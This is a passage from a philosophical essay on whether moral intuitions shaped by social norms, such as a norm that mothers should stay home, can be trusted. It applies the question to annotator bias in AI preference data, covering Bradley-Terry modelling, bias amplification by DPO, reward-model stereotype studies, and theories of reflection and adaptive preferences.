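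Benson's argument also limits the feminist objection. Moody-Adams assumes that a culture capable of impairing anyone's moral judgement would impair nearly everyone's, on nearly all moral matters. Benson rejects both assumptions. Aristotle and the slave held different social positions and lacked different evidence, and either could have judged well about matters other than slavery. If distortion is this uneven, one person's sound judgements can expose another's errors. Still, few people have reflected more carefully than Aristotle, and he misjudged slavery, which is discouraging for anyone who relies on reflection alone.

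### The cultural-flourishing test

Cameron turns Moody-Adams's argument into a test of intuitions, although Moody-Adams does not discuss intuitions. On this test, an intuition is acceptable if it tends to help a culture flourish and suspect if it tends to bring about the culture's demise. The test is attractive because it does not depend on how well an intuition fits with a person's other beliefs, so even a perfectly consistent set of sexist intuitions could fail.

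But the test doesn't follow from the argument. Moody-Adams claims that a culture would die out if it ruined people's general capacity for judgement. A particular false belief could still do the culture no harm, or help it last. Benson notes that slavery needed many slaves to accept some of its norms, because masters depended on their willing cooperation for work such as cooking and child care. If flourishing means lasting a long time, a slave's belief that slavery was legitimate passes the test because it helped the system to last.

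Flourishing could instead mean that people in the culture live well and treat each other justly. The slave's belief then fails the test, but someone applying the test needs to know what justice requires, and will use the intuitions being tested to decide that. Two annotators could agree that a good culture looks after its children but disagree about whether mothers who travel for work threaten it. Cameron admits that "culture" and "flourishing" are contentious terms and that the test is not very practical. Cameron also says that passing it may be necessary for an intuition to be reliable but not sufficient.

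### Does responsibility show that an error was detectable?

Cameron also draws a more general argument from Moody-Adams. If social forces had warped people's intuitions beyond their power to notice, people would not be responsible for the resulting beliefs. But they are responsible, so the warping is not beyond their power to notice, and the beliefs "must be reliable in spite of such warping".

The last step doesn't follow, since being responsible for a judgement doesn't make it reliable. A student who fails an exam after ignoring the textbook is responsible for the wrong answers because they could have learned the right ones. Likewise, people who choose not to know that a practice is wrong are responsible for a false belief. Their responsibility shows at most that they could have found the error, not how often people in their position do.

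It may not show even that much. Botting (2015), in *Inabilities, Excuses and Exemptions*, agrees with Moody-Adams that inability does not generally excuse people, but denies that affected ignorance is the reason. For Botting, people have responsibilities because they belong to certain kinds of group and take part in what these groups do together. If this is right, a person could be responsible for a group's wrong without having had any way to recognise it. *Vice, Blameworthiness and Cultural Ignorance* (2017) also argues that ignorance can be culpable when a whole culture shares it, and denies that the fault usually lies in an earlier act that the person knew to be wrong. Benson argues that people who could have recognised a wrong need not be culpable for failing to do so. Even if the Greek slave could have worked out that slavery was wrong, it would be unfair to demand it of him.

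The premise that people are responsible also needs support. Moody-Adams thinks people are to blame for ignorance they could have avoided. On her account, anyone who blames the annotator for not seeing through the rule about mothers must first show that the annotator could have done so. It would be circular to infer this from the claim that the annotator is to blame.

Cheshire Calhoun's *Responsibility and reproach* (1989) gives a more careful account of when people can know better, distinguishing normal moral contexts from abnormal ones. In a normal context, people share a moral language, mostly agree on the rules and reason in similar ways, so nearly anyone who thinks about an act can tell whether it is right, wrong or controversial. An abnormal context arises when one group, such as feminist critics, makes moral discoveries faster than they can spread, so the group can see that a common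 practice is wrong but most other people cannot yet.

Cameron uses this distinction to refine Moody-Adams's view, but it weakens the argument from responsibility. Calhoun concludes that in abnormal contexts people are not to blame for wrongs that everyone around them accepts. Reproaching them can still be reasonable, because reproach makes the new standard public and shows that it is binding. The feminist objection is most worrying when a norm is so widely accepted that few people notice it, and these are the cases in which Calhoun excuses people. Anyone who accepts her conclusion therefore cannot use blame to argue that the error was detectable in these cases.

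She does offer some encouragement, because in her abnormal contexts at least one group has found the error. But outsiders may not be able to recognise that group. The annotator may know several groups that believe they are ahead of public opinion. Some want mothers to have the same careers as fathers, and others want both parents to work less. They can't all be right, and their confidence doesn't show which of them are. Tracy Isaacs proposed in 1997 that people in such contexts should rely more on dialogue than on reproach. Cameron agrees, partly because people who reproach others assume that they themselves already have the right answer.

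### Sher on equally careful people

Sher (2001), in *But I Could Be Wrong*, explains that two facts together make it hard to tell who has the right answer. People often disagree with others about what they themselves ought to do, and with a different upbringing and experiences, they would have held almost any of the views they now reject.

The influence of upbringing and the existence of disagreement are each less troubling alone. Sher observes that children who learn arithmetic by rote would have believed different sums if their teachers had taught those instead, but the teachers chose these sums because there are good reasons to accept them. If I merely disagree with someone, I can suppose that their upbringing misled them. But when I put the two facts together, I have to admit that my own upbringing could have misled me in the same way.

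Sher accepts that reflection can correct beliefs that people first absorbed without reasons, and even their ways of weighing evidence. But he points out that the people who disagree with me have reflected too. As Cameron reports, Sher lists vegetarians, pacifists, opponents of abortion, fundamentalists and egoists among the intelligent people who reach incompatible conclusions. I may have purged my thinking of error better than some of them, but it "strains credulity" that I have done better than all of them, or even most.

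That last remark proves less than it seems to. Someone with a 60% chance of being right on each of ten unrelated questions has about a 99.4% chance of being wrong on at least one, but is still more likely to be right than wrong on each question. Sher's stronger point is that I can't use my careful reflection as evidence against an opponent who has reflected just as carefully.

A person can sometimes point to a specific advantage instead. Sher considers a society that blames diseases on spirits because it knows nothing of microorganisms. I would share that belief if I had grown up there, but this doesn't undermine my own view, because I can identify the evidence that I have and they lack. The annotator might have a similar advantage on how children cope with a parent's absence, for example from reading good research. It is much harder to name evidence that would give them an advantage on whether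 mothers owe their children more than fathers do.

Sher also limits the feminist objection. Even if some massive error has corrupted all past moral reflection by rationalising the power of the privileged, Sher notes, reflection may still improve matters, since the people who allege such an error are trying to expose it. Frye, Anderson and Walker grew up in societies with the norms they criticise, so the distortion can't be total. But they spent years on the subject and had the help of other critics, so their success is little evidence of what an ordinary person would notice in ten minutes.

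Sher concludes that even if my moral judgements are no more likely to be true than anyone else's, it is rational for me to act on them because they are mine. If I refused, I would have no basis for reasoned decisions. Cameron finds this too pessimistic, because admitting that somebody else may be right does not imply that there is no way to find out who is.

Sher's reason also applies better to a person who has to act than to an annotator. The mother has to decide about the job, and can hardly rely on anyone's judgement but her own. A developer training a model can compare many people's judgements, and the fact that a particular annotator holds a judgement is no reason to build it into advice for strangers.

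Wedgwood (2010), in *The moral evil demons*, offers a different reason for trusting oneself. Wedgwood argues that what it is rational for a person to believe depends on that person's own mental states, and that this creates a basic asymmetry between the person's own intuitions and other people's beliefs. The title refers to undetectable influences, such as upbringing, that cause systematic moral error. Wedgwood may well be right about rationality. But the asymmetry holds for everyone, so people misled by such influences have as much right to trust their intuitions as people who weren't, and those around them still can't tell the two apart.

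### Four values to weigh

Cameron responds to these difficulties with a less ambitious proposal, replacing Sidgwick's four tests with four values that a person weighs against one another. An intuition can do badly on any one of them without being ruled out.

Cameron replaces Sidgwick's demand for clear terms with a request to avoid unjustified vagueness. Precision is usually worth having, but ethics needs the word "justice", which has resisted exact definition since Plato. Walker gives another reason for leniency. She opposes what she calls the theoretical-juridical model of ethics. Beck (2016), in *Naturalizing Moral Reasoning in Bioethics*, quotes her description of it as a compact set of "law-like moral principles" that yield a verdict when someone adds the facts. Walker thinks this model pushes people towards abstraction and away from stories and comparisons, which show how a situation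 differs from others. An abstract description may leave out details that matter a great deal. Khader, in *How is Feminist Philosophy Nonideal Theory?*, argues that theorists often describe the world in ways that give too much weight to the interests and perspectives of dominant groups. "A parent considers a job with travel" is precise, but it omits who currently does the work at home.

Cameron's second value is strong objectivity, Sandra Harding's term for examining one's own social position and assumptions as critically as one examines one's subject. Sidgwick hoped that careful reflection would separate clear intuitions from mere convention. Cameron thinks it is hopeless to look for intuitions free of social influence, because social forces have probably shaped every intuition that people hold widely and strongly. People should instead find out where their intuitions come from and take those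 origins into account. Someone who feels that promiscuity is worse in a woman than in a man can trace this intuition to old ideas about female purity and should immediately become suspicious of it, though Cameron doesn't say they must automatically reject it.

Cameron also wants people to balance consistency against having several values. Utility and fairness both matter, and they conflict if the arrangement that makes people happiest requires exploiting a few of them. Someone who insists on perfect consistency might discard fairness to remove the conflict, and would lose something important. Cameron distinguishes such tension from outright contradiction, which people should still resolve.

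The fourth value, attention to marginalised voices, replaces Sidgwick's test of dissent. Sidgwick preferred the moral thought of "the reflective few" to that of the many. Cameron objects that experts usually represent their society's dominant views, so asking whether they agree would protect the norms most in need of scrutiny. One of Walker's examples is the case of Homer Plessy, in which white American judges upheld racial segregation. They dismissed the complaint that the law marked black people as inferior, saying that black people had merely chosen to interpret it that way. The judges were highly educated, but they lacked the evidence Plessy had from experiencing segregation, and they saw no reason to learn from it.

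The rule about mothers does no better on these values than on Sidgwick's tests, since it has a long history of keeping women out of paid work and many mothers object to it. But two annotators could weigh all this honestly and still disagree. One might give most weight to mothers who report pressure to give up careers they wanted. The other might listen to mothers who say society undervalues the care they give, and might add that the ideal of the ambitious professional has a questionable social history of its own. Cameron neither ranks the values nor gives a rule for deciding whose complaint counts for more.

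Weighing also creates opportunities for bias that a strict test would remove. Sidgwick's consistency test would not let the annotator simply keep one rule for mothers and another for fathers. Under Cameron's approach, they might describe the double standard as a tension between equality and care, and decide to live with it. Cameron would object if the judgements really contradicted each other, but the annotator decides whether they do, and the norm may influence that decision too.

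Cameron concedes that the four values do not refute the feminist objection and are too loose to serve as a decision procedure. They are meant to encourage humility and make errors easier to find. This is reasonable advice for someone thinking through their own moral views, but the looseness makes the method hard to evaluate. Until someone fixes the weights, nobody can say which judgements pass or measure how many of those are biased.

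## How annotators' biases enter preference data

Annotators' judgements leave a record, unlike a person's private weighing of values. Developers store each choice between two replies, so researchers can look for a social norm in the choices, in the reward model and in the finished model's output.

### A shared norm in the Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models use the Boltzmann rule with β absorbed into the scores, a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If replies A and B have scores r_A and r_B, an annotator prefers A with probability

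P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) points out that this formula treats every choice as a noisy but unbiased measurement of how much better one reply is than the other.

Suppose instead that the annotators share the norm that mothers should stay close to home. Each reply's score is then its quality, plus a bonus b if it fits the norm. If the two replies to the travelling mother are equally good and b = 0.5, they choose the reply urging her to refuse the job with probability σ(0.5), or about 62%. The bonus can also make the worse reply win more often. If the other reply is better by 0.3, unbiased annotators would choose it 57% of the time, but these annotators choose it only 45% of the time.

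Adding annotators who share a bias measures the bias more precisely but doesn't reduce it. The standard error on the 62% is about five percentage points with 100 independent comparisons and about half a point with 10,000. With the larger sample, the reward model gives the conforming reply an advantage closer to exactly 0.5. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, make the same point about other survey errors. Asking the wrong population and people's tendency to pick the first option on a list both distort a large sample as much as a small one.

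The last stage of training can make the bias much larger, even though developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Ferrara and colleagues show that, if this training reaches its optimum, a bonus b multiplies the odds of a conforming reply by e^(b/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.1 and b = 0.5, the factor is about 148. A model that would otherwise have written the two replies equally often would then write the conforming one more than 99% of the time, although annotators preferred it only 62% of the time.

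Real training may stop short of this end point, so Ferrara and colleagues tested what happens in practice. They took pairs of AI replies and signed each reply with a first name suggesting a woman or a man and a white or a black person. Sixty simulated annotators voted on the pairs, with an average bonus of about 1 each for women's names and black-coded names. The researchers then trained a small language model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that learns from the choices without a separate reward model. After training, the model signed with a woman's name 96% of the time, up from about half, and with a black-coded name 99% of the time, up from 52%. Because the annotators were simulated, the experiment shows how training amplifies a shared bias but doesn't measure how biased real annotators are.

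### Biases that researchers have measured

The early evidence on real annotators comes from toxicity labels, where people mark a text as offensive or harmless. Maarten Sap and colleagues found racial bias in these labels in 2019, as Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) note in *Rejected Dialects*. Annotators were more likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American Language, a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. In 2022, Sap and colleagues also showed that annotators' identities and beliefs influence how they label toxic language.

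Comparisons of AI replies give less clear evidence. In *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025), participants chose between a reply that developers had modified to reduce risk and an unmodified one. They preferred the modified reply 66.8% of the time. Participants whose first language was South Asian were 50% less likely to prefer it than native English speakers, and those with a Latin-based first language were 30% less likely. But the study found no statistically significant overall effect of location, language or experience, so chance may explain much of these gaps. According to *Beyond Demographics* (2025), the effects of annotators' identity seem strongest when the text concerns their own group, as when LGBTQ annotators rate homophobic content. If so, mothers might differ from other annotators on the travelling-mother question but agree with them about most other things.

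The evidence of a bias towards agreement is clearer. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found, in existing preference data, that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's stated views. If the mother writes that she already feels guilty about leaving her children, annotators may favour the reply that says she is right to feel guilty.

The most complete evidence tracing bias from people's choices to a finished model comes from images. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) examines two datasets, HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic, in which people chose the image that better matched a caption. It looks at pairs with a man in one image and a woman in the other, grouped by activity, such as baking or fishing. In HPDv2 people favoured men for 18 of 26 activities, and in Pick-a-Pic they favoured women for 11 of 18. These counts alone are weak evidence of bias. If a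 coin toss decided each activity, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would occur about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 7 about half the time. The two images in a pair may also differ in ways other than the person's sex.

The evidence from the later stages is more convincing. Developers had trained one reward model on HPDv2 and another on Pick-a-Pic, both starting from the same image model, which slightly favoured women. On average, the HPDv2 reward model scored images of men 0.60 standard deviations higher than images of women, while the Pick-a-Pic one scored images of women 0.12 higher. Cai and colleagues then used each reward model to train the same video generator. Before this training, the generator showed men about 90% of the time when prompts did not mention sex. Training with the HPDv2 reward model raised this to about 96%, and training with the Pick-a-Pic one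 lowered it to about 69%.

In a further test, Cai and colleagues built one dataset in which the image of a man always won and another in which the image of a woman always won. The first led to a generator that showed men about 98% of the time, and the second to one that showed men about 65% of the time. The datasets differed only in the direction of the preferences, so the preferences must have caused the difference. The data favouring women also made the videos more balanced, because the generator began with a strong bias towards men, so balanced output doesn't prove that the judgements behind it were unbiased.

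For text, most of the recent evidence comes from reward models rather than directly from annotators. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 16 reward models on StereoSet, a collection of short passages, each with a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation. Twelve of the models significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none favoured the opposite. One popular model, Skywork-8B, scored the stereotypical continuation higher in about 64% of the gender pairs, close to the 62% that a bonus of 0.5 would produce. For race, seven models favoured the stereotype and seven favoured the opposite.

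Another test, WinoGender, uses sentences that are identical except for a pronoun. Six models leaned towards men, four leaned towards women and six showed no clear preference. One model had almost no preference here but had one of the strongest preferences for gender stereotypes on StereoSet. Ghazaryan and Dönmez infer that the leanings on WinoGender mostly come from chance differences between training runs, because a bias in the models' overlapping preference data should have pushed them in the same direction. The StereoSet results are more uniform and could have a common source. That source could be the annotators, but reward models usually start out as language models, which may have learned the same stereotypes from ordinary text.

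The evidence on dialect is also hard to trace to annotators. Mire and colleagues used rules to translate 1,843 test comparisons, mostly in what they call White Mainstream English, into African American Language. They then checked how often each of 17 reward models gave the higher score to the reply marked as better. Accuracy fell by four percentage points on average, and the fall was statistically significant for 12 models. In one case, the prompt was a request for a partner's iPhone PIN. The model gave a refusal the higher score in the mainstream version, but when the translation dropped the word "is" from the question, it gave the higher score to the reply that revealed the PIN.

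All 17 models also gave higher scores to the mainstream versions than to the translated ones. But on 2,365 pairs of texts that people wrote or translated by hand, six models significantly favoured mainstream English and nine favoured African American Language, so some of the penalty may be for awkward translation. Students who spoke the dialect rated one part of the method only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues also found that preference datasets contain little African American Language, so the models may have had too few examples to learn from. That would be a fault in how developers collected the data, even if every annotator judged fairly.

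A reward model's scores can also depend on who is asking. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, found that one of the Skywork models scored the same reply higher when the prompt described a white or male person. This does harm when the model favours different kinds of reply for different people. Adding a constant to the score of every reply to prompts about men is harmless, because Bradley-Terry training compares replies to the same prompt and the constant doesn't change which one scores higher. In the travelling-parent case, the model would do harm if it gave "refuse the job" a bigger lead over the alternative for mothers than for fathers, but not if it scored all replies to mothers lower by the same amount. Demir and colleagues found some sign of this, since the advantage of white and male prompts was larger for replies that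 a model had written to those prompts.

Annotators can share influences other than norms. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long exposure to distressing material may lead annotators to favour replies that offer immediate comfort and validation. They propose an audit but report no measurements, and the evidence that such work causes strain comes mainly from content moderators. The possible effect is large enough to be worth testing. By their arithmetic, if annotators make 20% of their judgements under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply, the overall share of comforting replies chosen rises by three points, for example from 50% to 53%.

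Shared working conditions also make judgements less independent. In another of their illustrations, 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1. These annotators provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The smaller effective sample makes the three-point shift harder to detect but doesn't change its size.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk would look for preferences that drift during a work session or after a run of upsetting prompts. Preferences that stayed stable after the researchers controlled for changes in topic, model and instructions would count against the hypothesis. Such an audit might catch an annotator who recommends refusal only when exhausted, but it would miss one who recommends it on every shift because of a norm about mothers.

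### Three reasons to ask annotators

Whether a judgement counts as biased also depends on why the developer asked for it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators can play: extension, evidence and authority.

In the **extension** role, annotators apply the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time to judge. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI project whose researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". They tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In this role, a judgement is biased if it departs from what the designers would have said. If the designers hold the norm about mothers, an annotator who follows it does the job well, and one who rejects it as unfounded introduces errors.

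Annotators' judgements can serve as evidence about something the designers want to know. If the designers want to know a fact, such as whether a drug dose is safe, a judgement is biased when an influence unrelated to that fact produced it. Anthropic's early work comes close to giving annotators this role, since the company let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement. Designers may also want to know what a community thinks, for instance whether people find a phrase offensive. In that case a sexist judgement can be good evidence, because it accurately records one member's opinion. The bias to worry about is a sample that leaves out part of the community.

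When annotators act as an authority, they settle what the system should do, like a small legislature. The designers then have a reason to follow their judgements because of who the annotators are, whether or not they are likely to be right. Coyne doesn't think a lone annotator has such authority. A group might have it if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the designers have agreed to accept its decisions. Bias here is mainly unfairness in the procedure, such as a panel with hardly any mothers or a question whose wording favours one answer.

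Suppose an annotator advises mothers to refuse a job and fathers to take it, in otherwise identical cases, and can't point to any fact that justifies the difference. If the developer wanted evidence about what is good for children, it is reasonable to discard these judgements as unreliable. But if the developer chose the annotators to represent the public, discarding their judgements would be more like throwing out ballots because the voters had bad motives. Coyne thinks it makes little sense to treat annotators as legitimate stakeholders and then remove them for disagreeing with the designers or with one another.

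Coyne doesn't think annotators' discretion must be unlimited, though, and he requires their judgements about harm to reflect at least a reasonable view of what harm is. A developer could also announce in advance that the panel may not treat mothers and fathers differently without a reason, much as a constitution limits a parliament. The developer would be responsible for that rule and could not claim that the public had chosen it.

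Reflection avoids part of this difficulty because annotators who think again and change their votes are using their own authority, and nobody has overruled them. Reflective endorsement could therefore be legitimate where removing biased judgements is not. Developers could still abuse it by showing annotators only the considerations that favour one answer, or by asking them to reconsider only the votes that the developers dislike.

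Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate questions and choosing the annotators' role for each. The travelling-mother case raises at least three questions. How young children cope with a parent's absence is a factual question, so annotators should provide evidence, and those who know about children should count for more. Whether a reply sounds condescending depends largely on how people in the community hear it. Reasonable people disagree about how much a parent should sacrifice for a career, and Coyne thinks extension or authority suits such questions if no independent standard settles them.

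A believer in moral facts, such as Cameron, could object that there is an independent standard here and that people haven't agreed on what it requires. Coyne's scheme can partly accommodate this objection, because he recommends authority for some political controversies even where an objective answer exists. But developers still have to classify the norm about mothers, and they can't do that by examining the votes it produces. If they treat the norm as a reasonable value, they must count those votes, but if they treat it as a factual mistake, they may discard them.

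### What agreement can and cannot reveal

Developers often check annotators' work by measuring how far they agree. One common measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Cohen's kappa is (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of cases on which two annotators agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. If they agree on 90 of 100 comparisons and would be expected to agree on 50 by chance, kappa is 0.8, which most researchers would consider good. Kappa is the same whether they agree because they both know a lot about children or because they both grew up with the same norm.

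Filtering annotators by agreement can make the data worse. Suppose nine of ten annotators follow the norm about mothers and the tenth judges by how the children would fare. The tenth will disagree with the others more often than they disagree with each other, and so will look like the least competent. If the developer removes that person, measured agreement rises, but the developer loses the only independent judgements.

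Ferrara and colleagues prove that this problem is not specific to any one measure. Suppose one annotator prefers the reply urging refusal 55% of the time and another prefers it 69% of the time, which corresponds to score gaps of 0.2 and 0.8. The replies may be equally good, with the annotators biased towards refusal by 0.2 and 0.8. Refusal may instead be better advice by 0.2, so that the first annotator is unbiased and the second is biased towards it by 0.6. Or it may be better by 0.8, so that the second is unbiased and the first is biased against it by 0.6. All three explanations predict the same votes. In general, adding any amount to the quality of every conforming reply and subtracting the same amount from every annotator's bias leaves all the probabilities unchanged. With enough overlap between annotators, researchers can estimate from the votes how much more biased one annotator is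 than another, but not how biased the group is as a whole.

Methods that look for disagreement therefore tend to miss a shared bias. In the experiment with signatures, a method that gives more weight to the groups a model serves worst removed only 4% to 18% of the shift that DPO had caused. Ferrara and colleagues' own method removed 81% to 95%, but they had to specify which feature of the replies to discount. Their method also keeps the starting model's rate of using each name unless someone chooses another, and their starting model used the names about equally often. They suggest that judgements from a few annotators known to be unbiased could supply the missing information, but the developer would need a way to identify these annotators.

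It also isn't clear how well the method would handle social bias in real annotators. Ferrara and colleagues know of no public preference dataset that both identifies its annotators and labels the replies for gender or race, so with 227 real annotators they could test only length and formatting. Annotators strongly favoured longer replies, but a longer reply is sometimes better, so the researchers could not tell from the votes how much of the preference was bias.

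Disagreement is not a reliable sign of error either. Coyne argues that agreement measures suit tasks where all annotators are trying to identify the same thing, such as a fact or the designers' views, but not tasks where they represent a population with varied opinions or decide a question on its behalf. Vague instructions can also produce disagreement. OpenAI asked the InstructGPT annotators to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but an annotator could interpret this as asking about company policy, community standards or their own opinion. Coyne suspects that such confusion partly explains why agreement is often low.

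Averaging annotators' answers discards the information that some of their disagreements contain. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite work by Aida Davani and colleagues, who found that models that keep annotators' individual perspectives can outperform models trained on the majority's answer on subjective tasks. They also cite jury learning, a method by Mitchell Gordon and colleagues that makes the choice of judges explicit but still requires a developer to choose which groups of annotators decide a question and in what proportions.

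In the earlier example, seven of ten annotators preferred the reply urging the travelling mother to refuse the job. Suppose the three who disagreed are mothers who have travelled for work, a fact the pooled votes don't record. They may know from experience that children cope well, or they may be defending a decision they once made. To find out, the developer would have to ask all ten for their reasons and see whether any change their minds.

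## Reflection by one person

A developer can check the ten annotators' judgements by asking them to think again, which needs no equipment and no second person. Each annotator returns to the judgement that the mother should refuse the job, this time without haste, strong emotion or anything to gain. They look for reasons for and against it, ask whether those reasons are any good, and then stand by the judgement or withdraw it. Sidgwick's test of careful reflection works in much the same way. The developer then has a set of endorsed judgements, most with reasons attached, and has to decide how much more to trust them than before.

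### Rawls's filters

Rawls described suitable conditions for this second look in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rechnitzer and Schmidt list four in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough* (2022). The person must want to get the answer right, be calm and clear-headed, not expect to gain or lose by the answer, and be confident of it or at least give the same answer over time.

These filters catch some common mistakes. An annotator who clicks at random to finish early doesn't want the right answer. One who has just read twenty distressing messages may not be calm, and one who fears losing work for disagreeing with the majority has a stake in the result. The confidence filter removes guesses. Lenman (2015), in *Moral Inquiry and Mob Psychology*, thinks the filters all serve to find judgements that stay stable under reflection. A judgement that someone makes in a panic can therefore still count if they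 stand by it after calming down.

A norm learned in childhood can still pass every filter, because someone can hold it calmly, confidently and with nothing to gain. Rechnitzer and Schmidt stress that Rawls meant to exclude only obvious sources of error and never claimed that the surviving judgements were likely to be true. His early work also required a competent moral judge, but that would not have excluded the norm either, because any adult with intellectual integrity and some basic education qualified, whatever their social background.

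The confidence filter can even strengthen a bias. Suppose that 60 of 100 annotators recommend refusal because of the norm, and the other 40 disagree after thinking about this particular family. People whose friends all share their view may well feel surer of it, so suppose that 54 of the 60 are confident but only 24 of the 40 are. Discarding the hesitant judgements then raises support for refusal from 60% to 69%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person with far-right commitments who also sees some appeal in equality but has little confidence in it. The filter would discard the judgements that could have led this person to change their mind.

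The rule against having a stake causes a different problem. If the three annotators who disagreed with the other seven are mothers who travelled for work, they have an interest in believing that children cope well. Excluding them would leave a unanimous panel. Rechnitzer and Schmidt discuss a similar objection, that the rule could exclude what members of marginalised groups say about their own unfair treatment. They think the rule can be read more charitably, as only requiring a person to ask whether they would still agree if the matter did not affect them. But they doubt that someone who thinks "I am being treated unfairly here" should have to pass even this test before the judgement counts for anything. They would drop the filters altogether and correct errors at later stages of reasoning.

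### Frankfurt on endorsing a desire

Lenman compares moral inquiry to a political process in which people look for ways of living that they can all accept on reflection. He does not think it aims to discover facts independent of people. On this view, stable endorsement is close to the aim of the inquiry, though it still matters whether the endorsement is really the person's own.

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) gives the best-known account of what makes a desire someone's own. Frankfurt observed that people have desires about their desires. He imagined two drug addicts. The unwilling addict hates his craving and wants to act on some other desire, so when he gives in to the craving, he feels that a force other than himself has moved him. The willing addict is content with his craving and would try to renew it if it faded. Frankfurt thought that people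 make a desire more truly their own when they want it to be the one that moves them to act.

Some annotators resemble the unwilling addict. Someone who rejected the norm about mothers years ago may still feel drawn to the reply that urges refusal, notice the pull, and decide not to act on it. Reflection identifies the bias here because the person already disagrees with it. The bias is harder to identify this way when an annotator feels the same pull and is content with it.

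Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is just one more desire, and asked why it should have any special authority. If it needs the support of a still higher desire, the series never ends. Frankfurt answered in 1987 that a person can commit to a desire when they see no conflict that more thought would need to settle. Someone who has added up a column of figures can likewise reasonably stop checking the sum once they are confident that further checking would not change the answer.

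This explains how people can stop reflecting without being arbitrary. But repeating an addition is a good check because correct addition gives the same sum each time, while careless slips usually give different ones. Someone who makes a systematic mistake, such as always forgetting to carry, also gets a stable answer. Similarly, an annotator whose other beliefs all fit the norm will find no conflict and no reason to keep reflecting.

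### The deferential wife and adaptive preferences

Thomas Hill described such a person, the Deferential Wife, in *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973). She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to another city for his career. She seldom forms interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She is not frightened or confused. She agrees that women are as able as men. She would easily pass Frankfurt's test, because she believes that a woman's proper role is to serve her family and is proud of doing it well.

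Hill nevertheless thought that the Deferential Wife had the wrong attitude to her own rights. A woman who knew that her wishes mattered as much as her husband's might still choose to give way to him, but the Deferential Wife does not see that she is giving up anything she is entitled to. Hill's diagnosis depends on the moral claim that husbands and wives have equal standing, not on how long she has reflected. She would have to accept that claim before she could recognise her mistake.

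In *Autonomy and the Feminist Intuition* (2000), Natalie Stoljar used cases like this to argue against procedural theories of autonomy. These theories count a preference as autonomous, or self-governed, if the person formed or reviewed it in the right way, whatever its content. Stoljar's "feminist intuition" is that preferences influenced by oppressive norms of femininity are not autonomous. Her main example comes from Kristin Luker's interviews in the 1970s with women who had sought abortions after taking risks with contraception. Many had weighed the pros and cons before taking the risk. For example, using contraception meant admitting that they planned to have sex, which they thought improper for a woman, and pregnancy could prove their worth. Stoljar argued that these women could satisfy the usual procedural conditions, so the problem with their preferences must lie in the content of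 the norms behind them.

If she is right, individual reflection cannot show that a preference is free of oppression, because reflection is itself a procedure. But anyone who applies her argument must already know which norms are oppressive, which is what the annotator hoped to learn by reflecting.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) proposes judging preferences by how they formed, which doesn't require a list of bad norms. Elster called a preference adaptive when an unconscious process adjusts it to fit what is available, sparing the person the frustration of wanting something out of reach, as when the fox in the fable decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour. He contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might. A woman who grew up where no employer would hire a mother might come to think that paid work is unpleasant and that she never wanted it. If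 she reflects, she will find that she is content, because the process has made her so. She would endorse her preference whether home life suits her or she has merely had no alternative.

Elster's criterion is about how a preference arose, and many harmless preferences arise in this way. Someone who was too short for professional basketball and came to love chess has nothing to regret. Serene Khader therefore added a standard of well-being in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). For Khader, a preference is adaptive in the troubling sense if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, formed under conditions that did not support flourishing, and would probably change under better ones. She focuses on women in poor countries and rejects the idea that they generally lack autonomy or self-respect. A woman who eats less than her husband may know that this is unfair and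 do it because his goodwill is her only security. Reflection would not remove such a preference, and its persistence would not mean she was confused, but an income of her own might change it quickly.

Many philosophers find it disrespectful to override preferences that people endorse. Uma Narayan argued this in 2002, using interviews with veiled women in a Sufi community in Delhi. The women disliked some of the restrictions on them but valued other things that came with the practice, such as their standing in the community. Narayan argued that outsiders who treat such women as dupes ignore the thought they have given to their situation. She wanted a low threshold for autonomy, on which a normal adult's choice deserves respect unless somebody coerces her outright, even if her options are bad. A state that ignores people's choices whenever it disapproves of the norms behind them could claim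 authority over nearly everyone, since everyone has absorbed norms.

This is a strong reason not to interfere with the Deferential Wife, but a much weaker reason to believe her when she says that serving a husband is a woman's proper role. People can respect a friend's decision to marry someone and still think that the friend has misjudged him. The argument also protects only people's authority over their own lives, and the annotator is judging someone else's. If the travelling mother says that she has thought it over and wants to stay at home, an assistant should help her to do that. If the annotator endorses the same choice on her behalf, that endorsement should count only if it is a good guide to what would help her, or if the developer has given annotators the authority to decide.

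### Reasons for choices that people did not make

The philosophical cases show that reflection can fail. Experiments give some idea of how people behave when asked to defend a judgement, and the most striking ones use sleight of hand.

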